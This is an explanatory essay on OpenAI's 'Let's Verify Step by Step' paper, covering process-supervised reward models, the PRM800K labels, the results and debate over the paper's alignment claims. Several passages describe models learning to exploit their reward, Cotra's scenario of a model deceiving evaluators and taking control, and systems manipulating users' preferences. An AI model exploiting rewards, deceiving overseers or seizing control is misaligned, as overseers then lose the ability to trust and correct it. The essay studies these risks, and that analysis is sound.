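# OpenAI's 2023 case for "Let's Verify Step by Step" as alignment research

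## What the paper tested and found

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, is about how to train a model that checks mathematical reasoning. OpenAI published it on 31 May 2023 with a blog post, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*. The main finding was that a checker became more reliable when it learned from human judgments of every step in a solution than when it learned only whether the final answer was right. OpenAI presented this as progress on both mathematics and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

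### Background

A language model working on a hard problem often writes out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning is usually called a chain of thought, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defined as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps". One wrong step can make the steps after it wrong, and in 2023 even the best models regularly made such errors.

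A reward model scores another model's outputs. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several outputs, or to train that model to produce outputs that score well. Either way, the accuracy of the reward model limits the quality of the result.

Lightman and colleagues compared two ways to train a reward model. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on whether the final answer is right, and produces an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM). Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning, and produces a process-supervised reward model (PRM). Outcome supervision is easy to automate in mathematics, since a computer can compare final answers. But automatic grading also counts a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. Someone has to read the steps to avoid these false positives. Researchers at DeepMind had already compared the two methods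 on grade-school problems in 2022 and found similar final scores, so the OpenAI team used harder problems, a stronger model and far more human labels.

The problems came from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 high-school competition problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). They span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty, and each has a final answer that a program can check. In one, the solver must count the different groups of two marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones; the answer is seven. The language models of 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems. On a sample of 20, a university student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Hendrycks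 and colleagues calculated that on existing trends a model would need around 10^35 parameters, an impractical number, to reach 40%.

### From labeled steps to a score

For the main experiment, the team built the generator, the model that writes candidate solutions, from the base version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The base version had been trained only to predict the next piece of text. The team trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, then briefly on its own correct solutions so that it would put each step on a new line. They did no further training after that and never used a reward model's scores to train the generator. The results therefore show how well a reward model picks solutions, but not how a model would behave after training on those scores.

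Human labelers then read the generator's solutions and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. OpenAI released these labels as a dataset called PRM800K. In one record, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps of the solution restate the goal and propose factoring both numbers. Both are correct but make no progress, and the labeler marked them neutral. The next step factors 200,000 as 2^9 · 5^4 instead of 2^6 · 5^5, and the labeler marked it negative.

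"Let's Verify Step by Step" defines the "neutral" label slightly differently in its main text and appendix. In the main text, the label covers ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, it covers any step that is correct, reasonable and easily checked, while a positive step must also move toward the solution. The final test score was similar whether neutral steps were counted as positive (78.2%) or negative (77.4%).

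The PRM learned to predict these labels by outputting, at the end of each step, a probability that the step is correct. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues scored each one by the probability that every step is correct, which they computed as the product of the step probabilities. A solution whose three steps score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 gets about 0.94. A solution with steps at 0.99, 0.30 and 0.95 gets about 0.28, because one low step score lowers the whole product. This rule slightly lowers the scores of long solutions, since ten steps at 0.99 multiply to 0.90 and thirty to 0.74. Using the lowest step score instead of the product avoids this effect and did about as well (77.6%).

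The ORM learned to predict whether a whole solution was correct. Its training labels usually came from an automatic check of the final answer, and its prediction at the last token served as the solution's score.

The team chose to label steps only up to the first error. For a correct solution, outcome and process supervision then both indicate that every step is right. For an incorrect solution, both show that there is a mistake, but only process supervision shows where it is. Labeling steps beyond the first mistake would have given the PRM a larger advantage. Stopping there also keeps the human labeling effort similar for both methods in fields without easy answer keys, where judging a solution wrong means finding its first mistake anyway.

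### The PRM800K dataset

The raw PRM800K dataset contains 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The team removed quality-control items and labels from tasks that a labeler could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to about 12,000 problems.

Labelers worked in two phases. In phase 1, which produced about 5% of the data, they judged several alternative versions of each next step and could write their own if all the alternatives were bad. This was slow, and solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded sensible but made no progress. In phase 2, the generator wrote complete solutions, and labelers then judged the steps until they reached the first negative one.

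Phase 2 also used active learning, which means choosing the examples a model can learn the most from. In each of ten rounds, the team ranked new solutions with their best PRM so far and sent labelers the highest-scoring ones that had reached a wrong answer, which they called "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so the labels were sure to correct something. Between rounds, the team retrained the PRM on all the new data. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset reach the correct answer, although 73.1% of the labeled steps are correct.

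Before starting phase 2, each labeler had to mark 30 screening questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The team then used 10 to 20 control problems per round to catch later lapses, and removed labelers whose work slipped too far. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. Outcomes therefore influenced the "process" labels in two ways, because labelers knew the correct answer and because the team selected solutions that had gotten it wrong.

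*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of ways to improve trained models, estimated that the labeling took thousands of hours. It assumed five seconds per label, which comes to about 1,100 hours for 800,000 labels. That is probably too low, since a labeler spent 278 seconds on the greatest-common-factor solution.

MATH has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. As the team collected more labels on the same training problems, they worried that the models would overfit, so they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set. They kept the other 500, chosen at random, for evaluation.

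### The large-scale result

The generator produced 1,860 solutions for each of the 500 problems. Each reward model ranked them, and the team checked the final answer of the top-ranked solution, a procedure called best-of-N. The PRM's top-ranked solution was correct on 78.2% of problems and the ORM's on 72.4%. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer without using a reward model, reached 69.6%.

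OpenAI called these 2023 results a new state of the art. Today, Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists a top score of 99.4% on the same 500 problems, and Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *MATH 500* benchmark because scores have saturated.

The PRM's lead grew as the number of candidate solutions rose. More candidates make it more likely that at least one is correct, but also that a bad one earns a high score by accident. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as candidates were added, while the PRM held steady. To showcase the PRM, Lightman and colleagues include a trigonometry problem that the generator solved in only 0.1% of 1,860 attempts, or about two, and the PRM ranked a correct attempt first. They also include failures, such as a problem in which Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the question is how likely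 the two bags are to match. The solution counts five ways instead of ten and gives 1/6 instead of 1/3, but the PRM did not detect the error.

The 5.8-point gap between the PRM and the ORM does not by itself show that step labels caused the improvement, because the two models' training data also differed in size, in how the team chose it, and in who judged it. The ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. This set was more than ten times the size of the PRM's and did not overlap with it. The PRM trained on hand-labeled solutions that active learning had skewed heavily toward wrong answers. Training the ORM on only the PRM's solutions would have put it at an unfair disadvantage, since so few of them were correct, and mixing in random samples did not help. Lightman and colleagues describe each training set as their best attempt with that form of supervision, and they ran a separate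 controlled experiment to compare the two.

### The small-scale comparison

A controlled test needed far more labels than people could affordably supply, so the team used the large PRM as a stand-in for the human labelers. They trained small models, similar in design to GPT-4 but with roughly 200 times less pretraining compute, on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator. The solutions were identical across conditions. Only the feedback varied:

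- Final-answer checking: a solution counts as correct if its answer matches the key.
- Whole-solution labels from the large PRM: a solution counts as correct only if the large PRM accepts every step.
- Step labels from the large PRM: each step gets a label, up to the first one that the large PRM rejects.

The large PRM rejected a step when it gave more than a 20% probability that the step was negative.

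Final-answer checking and whole-solution labels from the large PRM both give one verdict per solution, but only the large PRM can mark down a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The gap between their results therefore estimates the damage from these false positives, and whole-solution labels did noticeably better. The large PRM also supplied the step labels, so the gap between step labels and whole-solution labels estimates the value of knowing where the error is. When the small reward models chose among 500 solutions, step labels did better than whole-solution labels at every training set size. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates from the published graph that the improvement is about 8 percentage points over an outcome-supervised score of 52%.

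The small-model comparison is the paper's best evidence that step-level feedback itself helps. Lightman and colleagues regard whole-solution labels as the more relevant baseline, because MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of false positives, and the small PRM beats that baseline too. The main weakness is that the large PRM, itself trained on human step labels, stood in for human judges, so its errors passed into the small models. People judging whole solutions might have produced different outcome labels, but nobody tested this.

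Lightman and colleagues point to credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a long sequence is responsible for its result, to explain why the location of an error matters so much. An ORM that is given only the fact that a twenty-step solution failed has to infer where it failed. On hard problems nearly every solution contains an error, so one more "incorrect" label adds little information. Step labels show how many steps were correct before the first error and which step contains it.

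Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) complicated this account in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* by proving that learning from total rewards is not fundamentally harder than learning from step rewards, provided that the training data cover the relevant states and actions well enough. Their method fits step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then uses them as if they were given. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But "not harder" here means up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Their error bound grows with the 3/2 power of that number, a factor of about 32 for ten steps, so step labels could still have a large practical advantage. The proof also assumes that the total is the sum of true step rewards, and a false positive breaks that assumption. Credit assignment remains a plausible explanation of the 2023 result, though the experiment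 measured the advantage without testing what caused it.

### Data efficiency and fresh exams

The small-scale setup also let the team measure active learning. They trained a small selector model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each. From these they chose a training set of 80% convincing wrong-answer solutions and 20% the most convincing of the remaining solutions, then had the large PRM label it. Comparing the trend lines, they estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random sampling. That estimate is for a selector trained once. When they retrained the selector repeatedly, as they had the PRM while collecting PRM800K, training became unstable and the final models were no better.

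The MATH problems and their solutions circulate online, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them, which could have inflated all the MATH scores. The team therefore tested the large models on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and on the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions, all released after the team had compiled the pretraining data. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

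| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Lightman and colleagues report 224 questions in their text, but the rows of their table add up to 234. The PRM came first on every exam, including two outside mathematics, so memorized test problems cannot explain its whole advantage. The size of that advantage depends on what the PRM is compared with. On all three AP exams, the ORM did worse than a plain majority vote, and the PRM beat the vote by a total of only ten questions out of 150. On the AMC problems, which are the closest to MATH in style, the PRM was far ahead of the vote but only four points ahead of the ORM.

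## OpenAI's argument that the work served alignment

Lightman and colleagues make their safety case in two paragraphs under the heading "Alignment Impact". They argue that process supervision is "inherently safer" than outcome supervision because it rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of results that a model might reach by bad means. They add that even companies that care only about performance would have a reason to adopt it, since it also performed better. OpenAI's blog post repeats most of this and adds the broader claim that correcting models' logical mistakes is part of building safe AI.

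### Rewarding the reasoning

Outcome supervision can reward unwanted reasoning because it judges a solution only by its final answer. In a talk that OpenAI posted on its forum in July 2023, Hunter Lightman, the paper's first author, illustrated this with a solution to x² = 4 that reaches the right answer through some wrong steps. A model rewarded for such a solution learns to treat the wrong steps as acceptable.

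Lightman and colleagues call this habit "misaligned behavior" and cite the earlier DeepMind study as evidence that process supervision reduces it. "Misaligned" has a mild sense here. The model learned to do something its developers did not want because its training rewarded it, but it is not deceiving anyone or pursuing a goal of its own. The worry is that a more capable system could learn worse habits in the same way.

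OpenAI also expected process supervision to make reasoning easier to interpret. Because the model earns reward only for steps that human labelers accept, it has to write steps they can follow. If it were rewarded only for its answers, its reasoning could become unreadable without losing reward. Readable reasoning would let people see why a model reached a conclusion and object to a bad step before anyone acted on it. This benefit depends on the written steps reflecting how the model reached its answer, because labelers can judge only the text.

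Both claims are about the effects of training a model to write highly rated steps, but the 2023 experiments used the step labels only to train a reward model. OpenAI's blog post obscures this difference by saying that process supervision "directly trains the model" to write reasoning that people endorse. The experiments support the claims only indirectly, by showing that a reward model can learn to recognize good steps, which would be necessary for training a model to write them.

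In its blog post, OpenAI makes a broader claim about hallucinations, its term there for logical mistakes. It calls reducing them "a critical step towards building aligned AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do). In the corresponding sentence, "Let's Verify Step by Step" describes detecting and reducing hallucinations as "essential to improve reasoning capabilities". Both can be true, since people cannot rely on a system that makes frequent logical errors, and such a system also fails at more tasks. But the claim about hallucinations is the weakest part of the safety case, because a system that reasons without errors can still pursue the wrong aim.

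### Why outcomes can mislead

Lightman and colleagues cite Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, for the claim that process supervision is inherently safer. Ought was a research organization building Elicit, an AI research assistant.

Stuhlmüller and Byun place AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems divide a task into parts that humans understand, and people supervise the reasoning directly, while outcome-based systems learn as a whole from the final result. An outcome-based business adviser, for example, would learn to make whichever decisions had led to the highest returns. A process-based one would learn to make decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judged sensible in advance. People already trust some work because of its process alone. Engineers expected the James Webb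 Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, without having watched similar telescopes succeed.

Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that in the short run, process-based systems are more useful for tasks whose outcomes arrive too late or not at all, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and alignment research. AI that learns only from quick outcomes will get better at holding people's attention and persuading them than at helping them make good long-term decisions.

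Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that process-based systems are safer in the long run. Any measurable outcome is an imperfect proxy for what people want, and a capable enough system will find the easiest way to raise the measure, which could mean tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. People may be able to avoid this failure if they understand what each part of a system does and why it should do it well. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction".

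Lightman and colleagues warn that, in the long run, a model could become misaligned after learning to exploit its reward. One work they cite is *Without specific countermeasures*, a 2022 essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. The model earns the most reward by doing whatever makes its evaluators rate it highly, and sometimes that means deceiving them. Training therefore favors a model that deceives its evaluators when doing so earns more reward, and such a model might eventually take control away from people to secure its reward.

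Cotra's scenario fits the 2023 argument imperfectly because the model in it deceives human evaluators, and humans also label the steps. A labeler's approval of a step is only a proxy for the step being correct, and a model could learn to exploit that too. The argument is defensible if it claims only that approval of individual steps is a better proxy than a final result and harder to exploit.

One reason to believe this is the timing of the reward. A passage that a reader quoted in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a later paper on monitoring AI reasoning, gives the example of a system that could change what its users want. If developers reward the system for how satisfied users are later, it can get more reward by shifting their preferences toward things that are easy to provide. If an evaluator instead scores each action without waiting for its effects,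 such shifts add nothing to the reward, so training does not encourage them, though the system might still cause them by accident. In the purest form of this method, feedback never depends directly on outcomes, but outcomes did influence the labels in PRM800K.

OpenAI's method also falls well short of what Ought had in mind. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to limit the amount of computation that people cannot understand, but OpenAI applied step labels to the output of one very large network whose internal workings remained opaque. Other writers used the same vocabulary for different proposals. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023) describes a 7,000-word comment thread that was needed to work out what Holden Karnofsky meant by the term. A main part of his proposal was isolating the AI from the outside world while it is thinking, which played no part in OpenAI's experiments. An argument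 that one of these proposals is safe does not automatically apply to the others.

Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that training a whole system on its results would almost always do better on any single measure than process-based feedback. They noted that systems trained on results had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. They also wrote that impressive results from process-based feedback could change researchers' habits. OpenAI's paper reported such a result a year later, measured by the share of correct final answers, which should have favored outcome supervision.

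### The negative alignment tax

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines an alignment tax as what developers give up by building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one, such as time, computing power or performance. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses to a positive tax: get developers to accept it, through persuasion or coordination, or find methods that reduce it.

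Lightman and colleagues cite two works on alignment taxes. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ran experiments on these taxes at Anthropic, some with models that write code. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. That training lowered scores on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining data back in.

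Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and co-wrote "Let's Verify Step by Step", had discussed the InstructGPT losses a few months before the paper appeared. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates lost performance from resources spent on development, such as researchers' time and payments to labelers, and from delays before a model is ready to deploy. A performance tax is the amount by which the aligned model scores below the unaligned one, so it is negative if the aligned model scores higher.

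"Let's Verify Step by Step" measured only performance. Taking the ORM as the less safe method and the PRM as the safer one, the tax is

72.4 − 78.2 = −5.8 percentage points,

or 29 more problems solved out of 500. Leike also suggests measuring the tax as the extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If a model must always generate two answers and keep the better one to catch up, the tax is 100%. The 2023 result is negative on this measure too, because the PRM matched the ORM's best score with fewer than 1,860 candidate solutions.

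Process supervision cost more to develop than outcome supervision. A program can check the final answers to MATH problems for almost nothing, while step labels require people who can follow the mathematics. In the forum talk, Lightman said that the team eventually recruited mathematics and physics PhD students, for work that resembled a teaching assistant's job and paid slightly more. The labels were so expensive that the team could run the full process with GPT-4 only once. Lightman expected harder problems to need scarcer and more expensive experts, up to people who can judge solutions at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper does not report how much the labeling cost or how long it took.

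The higher labeling cost of process supervision does not cancel its performance gain, and OpenAI spared other researchers some of that cost by releasing PRM800K. The cost gap also shrinks in fields without answer keys, where outcome supervision needs human judges too. Lightman mentioned mathematical proofs, which have steps a person can check but no final answer to look up. The 2023 claim is still narrower than "negative alignment tax" suggests, because the total tax includes labeling costs and delays, both of which were higher for process supervision in mathematics.

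The calculation also assumes that the PRM is the safer method. OpenAI measured how often each reward model picked a correct answer and argued for the safety benefit separately. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a later defense of looking for such methods, says a technique should both steer models away from dangerous behavior and make them more capable. It warns against presenting capability gains as safety work when they bring no alignment benefit.

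### Why a performance gain might spread a safer method

OpenAI cared whether the alignment tax was positive or negative because competition pressures companies to deploy their most capable model, so they may reject a safety method that makes the model worse. Leike wrote in a 2022 post that customers can easily switch between language models, so being even 10% more expensive than a competitor could lose a company many of them. Leike gave a possible example: OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the cause.

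A safer method that also performs better would avoid this problem. In Christiano's terms, it would lower the tax enough that companies would adopt the method out of self-interest, without regulation or an agreement among competitors. OpenAI wrote that this could increase the use of process supervision and have "positive alignment side-effects".

A company that adopts process supervision for its higher scores loses that reason to keep it once another method scores higher. The argument that better performance will encourage adoption therefore depends on the advantage lasting as models improve and extending beyond mathematics. A comparison at one point in time could not show that the advantage would last, and the AP chemistry and physics results are only modest evidence that it extends to other subjects.

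### How the claim varied between venues

The alignment section has the same wording in the May 2023 preprint and the 2024 version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Both state without qualification that the results show a negative alignment tax, then say two sentences later that nobody knows how broadly the results will hold outside mathematics. The blog post qualifies the claim itself with "at least in the math domain". It also leaves out the phrase "inherently safer" and the warning about models that exploit their reward. It concludes that process supervision may offer "the best of both worlds" if the results generalize.

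OpenAI's leaders were more upbeat on social media. According to *'Show Your Working'*, a video about the paper made within a day of its release, chief executive Sam Altman called the result a positive sign for alignment, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever shared a post about it by Leike. Anthropic also treated process-oriented learning as a safety technique in 2023. Its website, quoted in the video, described the approach as possibly the most promising route to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human level.

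Lightman gave alignment less attention in the forum talk. The talk opened with the questions of what it means for a language model to reason and whether such models could ever solve unsolved problems. Lightman described the group's core question as how to strengthen what models learn about mathematics and reasoning, which make up a small part of human writing. Alignment came up near the end, after the experimental results, and Lightman said only that "it's possible" that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. Part of the audience had joined the forum for its mathematics group, which may explain the emphasis. Still, Lightman presented the project mainly as an attempt to improve reasoning, with alignment as a welcome implication.

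### Using process supervision to build an AI alignment researcher

Leike also valued the result for its bearing on training AI systems to do alignment research. That is one of three pillars in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, alongside training AI with human feedback and training AI to help people evaluate other AI. According to the video's account of Leike's launch posts, the paper was positive evidence for using process supervision to train a system for alignment research, because people could check its work more easily and it would also be better at the research.

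Leike explained the idea two months later on Filan's podcast (2023), in the episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*. OpenAI had just created a team, led by Leike and Sutskever, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Leike proposed giving the system small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and having people judge each suggestion when the system makes it. The system would not need to pursue long-term goals of its own, and nobody would have to wait years to see whether the research succeeded. Leike cited the mathematics paper as an example in which feedback on small steps worked better than feedback on the end result.

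In the same answer, Leike said it was "very unclear" whether step feedback would stay competitive with reinforcement learning on final answers in the long run. If step feedback fell behind, that would undermine the adoption argument, but Leike thought this mattered less for an automated researcher, which only has to be useful to the people running it, not win customers. In the 2022 post, Leike had estimated that a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable for this purpose. If automated alignment work would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

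This use of process supervision can therefore remain viable despite a positive alignment tax, but it still requires people who can tell good research steps from bad ones. Leike told Filan that ordinary human feedback would not scale to superintelligence because it depends on people understanding in detail what the system is doing. Human step labels depend on the same understanding, and Leike expected people to need AI assistance to evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone.

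## The case that the paper showed capability and not safety

OpenAI's alignment claims went further than its experiments, and some readers objected as soon as the paper came out. They thought Lightman and colleagues had shown how to get more math problems right, and had argued for a safety benefit but had not shown one.

### Reactions in 2023

One commenter on a forum where many alignment researchers write asked what an "aligned" chain of thought is in mathematics, what an unaligned one would look like, and how much of the safety language was for show. Another found the arguments for a negative alignment tax compelling, but wrote that the experiments were about improving capabilities and touched on safety only by analogy. A third joked about how shocking it was that better training data, made with more human effort, gave a better result.

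Lightman and colleagues call a chain of thought aligned if people endorse it, and in mathematics people endorse steps that are correct and sensible. By that definition, a model with more aligned reasoning is mostly a model that is better at mathematics. The two differ when a model reaches a right answer through wrong reasoning, and the paper does not report how often that happened in the solutions its reward models picked.

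Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), gave the broadcaster CNBC more practical objections. He wanted to examine the full dataset and examples. In remarks quoted in EPIC's *CNBC: OpenAI is pursuing a new way to fight A.I. ‘hallucinations’* (2023), he also doubted that the research alone would do much about misinformation and wrong answers "in the wild", and said it mattered whether OpenAI planned to use it in products. OpenAI met the request for data by releasing PRM800K with the paper. Winters's other doubts were fair, since the paper describes no product and OpenAI itself wrote that it did not know how far the results would hold outside mathematics.

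Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, welcomed the attempt to reduce errors but wanted people to read the paper as "corporate research". She pointed out that OpenAI had released a small set of human feedback but withheld basic details about the data behind GPT-4. Her complaint was more about accountability than process supervision, but OpenAI's limited release also restricted what outsiders could check. They could read the labels but could not rerun the main experiment, because the generator and both large reward models started from a GPT-4 base model that OpenAI had not released.

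### The generator never learned from the step labels

OpenAI writes in its blog post that it trained a model to a new state of the art by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Like the phrase "directly trains the model", this suggests that the model solving the problems received the rewards, but only the process reward model learned from the step labels. Later in the post, OpenAI describes the actual test, in which reward models ranked solutions that another model had already written. Lightman and colleagues are clearer in the paper, where they call training the generator with reinforcement learning "a natural next step" and intentionally leave it out.

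The experiments could not show the benefits that OpenAI expected from training a model this way, because the generator stayed fixed. For each problem, the reward models all ranked the same 1,860 solutions.

OpenAI's defenders reply that a PRM can make the reasoning users see more reliable without changing the generator, because users of the combined system would see only the top-ranked solution. They also argue that best-of-N is a mild test of how easily a reward model can be fooled, and that the PRM's growing lead over the ORM suggests it was harder to fool. But the generator wasn't trained on the PRM's scores, so its solutions could fool the PRM only by luck. A generator that was trained on them would be rewarded for solutions the PRM wrongly accepted, and could learn to produce more of them.

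A team at DeepMind had already used a PRM to train a generator on easier problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had a generator propose 96 versions of each step, kept the one their PRM scored highest, and repeated this until the solution was complete. They then trained the generator to imitate the results. Compared with using the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, this lowered the rate of wrong final answers from 14.1% to 12.9%. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.8% contained a reasoning error, compared with 3.5% before, a difference well within the noise. Training on step scores therefore did not improve the reasoning or visibly damage it.

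### Final answers as the measure of success

Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. A solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as a success for either reward model, so the PRM's 78.2% includes an unknown number of false positives. They also did not measure whether the model was honest, whether people found the chosen reasoning easier to follow, or whether a model trained on the step scores would game them. Their labelers could have read the solutions each reward model chose and counted the flawed ones, which would have tested the safety claim much more directly.

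Grading by final answers probably worked against the PRM, though. A solution with a correct answer and a faulty step counted as correct, so the grading didn't reward the PRM for scoring it low or penalize the ORM for choosing it. The PRM still did better, which is why OpenAI stressed that process supervision won "even when judged by outcomes". This makes the performance result more impressive, but it doesn't show how much better the reasoning was in the solutions the PRM chose.

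### What the DeepMind study found about reasoning errors

Uesato and colleagues did measure the reasoning, using a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. For each of ten systems, they had people check every step of its solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly. The "trace error" is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step. They reported it separately because, from a safety perspective, they cared most about errors that an easy check of the answer would miss.

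One such error came in a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and got the correct answer of 12.

The table shows the main results. "Final answers only" means the generator saw five worked examples in its prompt and then trained on only those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. "Human solutions" means it learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, which Uesato and colleagues count as a form of process supervision.

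| What the generator learned from | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
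| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for OpenAI's premise. The two systems got almost the same share of answers wrong, so they would have looked about equally good to anyone checking only the answers, but the one that learned only from final answers made reasoning errors far more often. When an ORM chose the solutions, both made fewer reasoning errors, but the gap stayed about the same, at 12.4% against 4.4%.

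Better reasoning also seemed to help a system choose which questions to decline. When a system could decline the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell about fivefold if the generator was trained on human solutions, but only about threefold if it was trained on final answers.

The study gives much less support to the comparison between a PRM and an ORM that OpenAI published six months later. When the generator had learned from human solutions, choosing answers with a PRM gave a trace error of 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for an ORM. When the reward models also helped train the generator, the PRM did worse, at 3.8% compared with 3.4%. These differences are too small to mean much, because the raters often disagreed. The PRM-trained system's 3.8% would be 0.5% if both raters had to find an error, and 7.1% if one was enough.

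Uesato and colleagues summarize their finding as 12.4% trace error for the best system trained directly on final answers, against 3.8% for their best process-based method. Only the second of these had trained on human solutions. Their table also includes a system that learned from human solutions first and final answers second, and its trace error was 3.7%. The large gap therefore reflects whether the generator started by learning from human solutions more than whether later feedback covered steps or outcomes.

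The ORM did so well because it had learned to check steps, even though its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its judgments matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields, bad behavior can produce good results, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied. If so, mathematics is one of the fields where process and outcome supervision should differ least in safety, and neither study could show how much they differ in fields where the difference matters more.

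The DeepMind team found little difference in final answers between process and outcome supervision, while the OpenAI team found a clear one. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the amount of feedback. The DeepMind PRM learned from 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, about one eightieth as many labels as PRM800K. In OpenAI's small-scale experiments, a little process supervision also performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only with more data. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in model strength and problem difficulty. The DeepMind PRM also started from the weights of the trained ORM, so its results don't isolate the effect of step labels.

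### How outcomes shaped the step labels

Process supervision is supposed to be safer because it does not depend on results, but results affected both which solutions were chosen for PRM800K and what labelers saw. Lightman and colleagues showed labelers the correct answers to help them catch their own misunderstandings, but withheld worked solutions so that labelers would not favor one route to the answer.

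OpenAI chose mostly solutions with wrong answers for labeling, so labelers had few chances to label a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. OpenAI had used that case to explain why process supervision is safer. In phase 2, which supplied about 95% of the labels, only 13.2% of solutions ended in a correct answer, and those were included because researchers had added them by hand or the automatic grader had made a mistake. The PRM could still learn what a bad step looks like from solutions that fail, and probably did. But the labeling effort went mainly into making the PRM better at finding correct answers.

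Showing labelers the answer did little harm in mathematics, where the answer key is reliable and a model cannot tamper with it. It would do more harm when labelers evaluate a business plan or advice. Uesato and colleagues note that a person who evaluates a step may be judging the step itself or deferring to the outcome. If the person defers to the outcome, feedback on steps is a form of outcome supervision, and a system that can make results look good can influence it. Nobody tested whether labelers who did not know the answers would have produced equally useful labels for PRM800K.

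### From MathGen to o1

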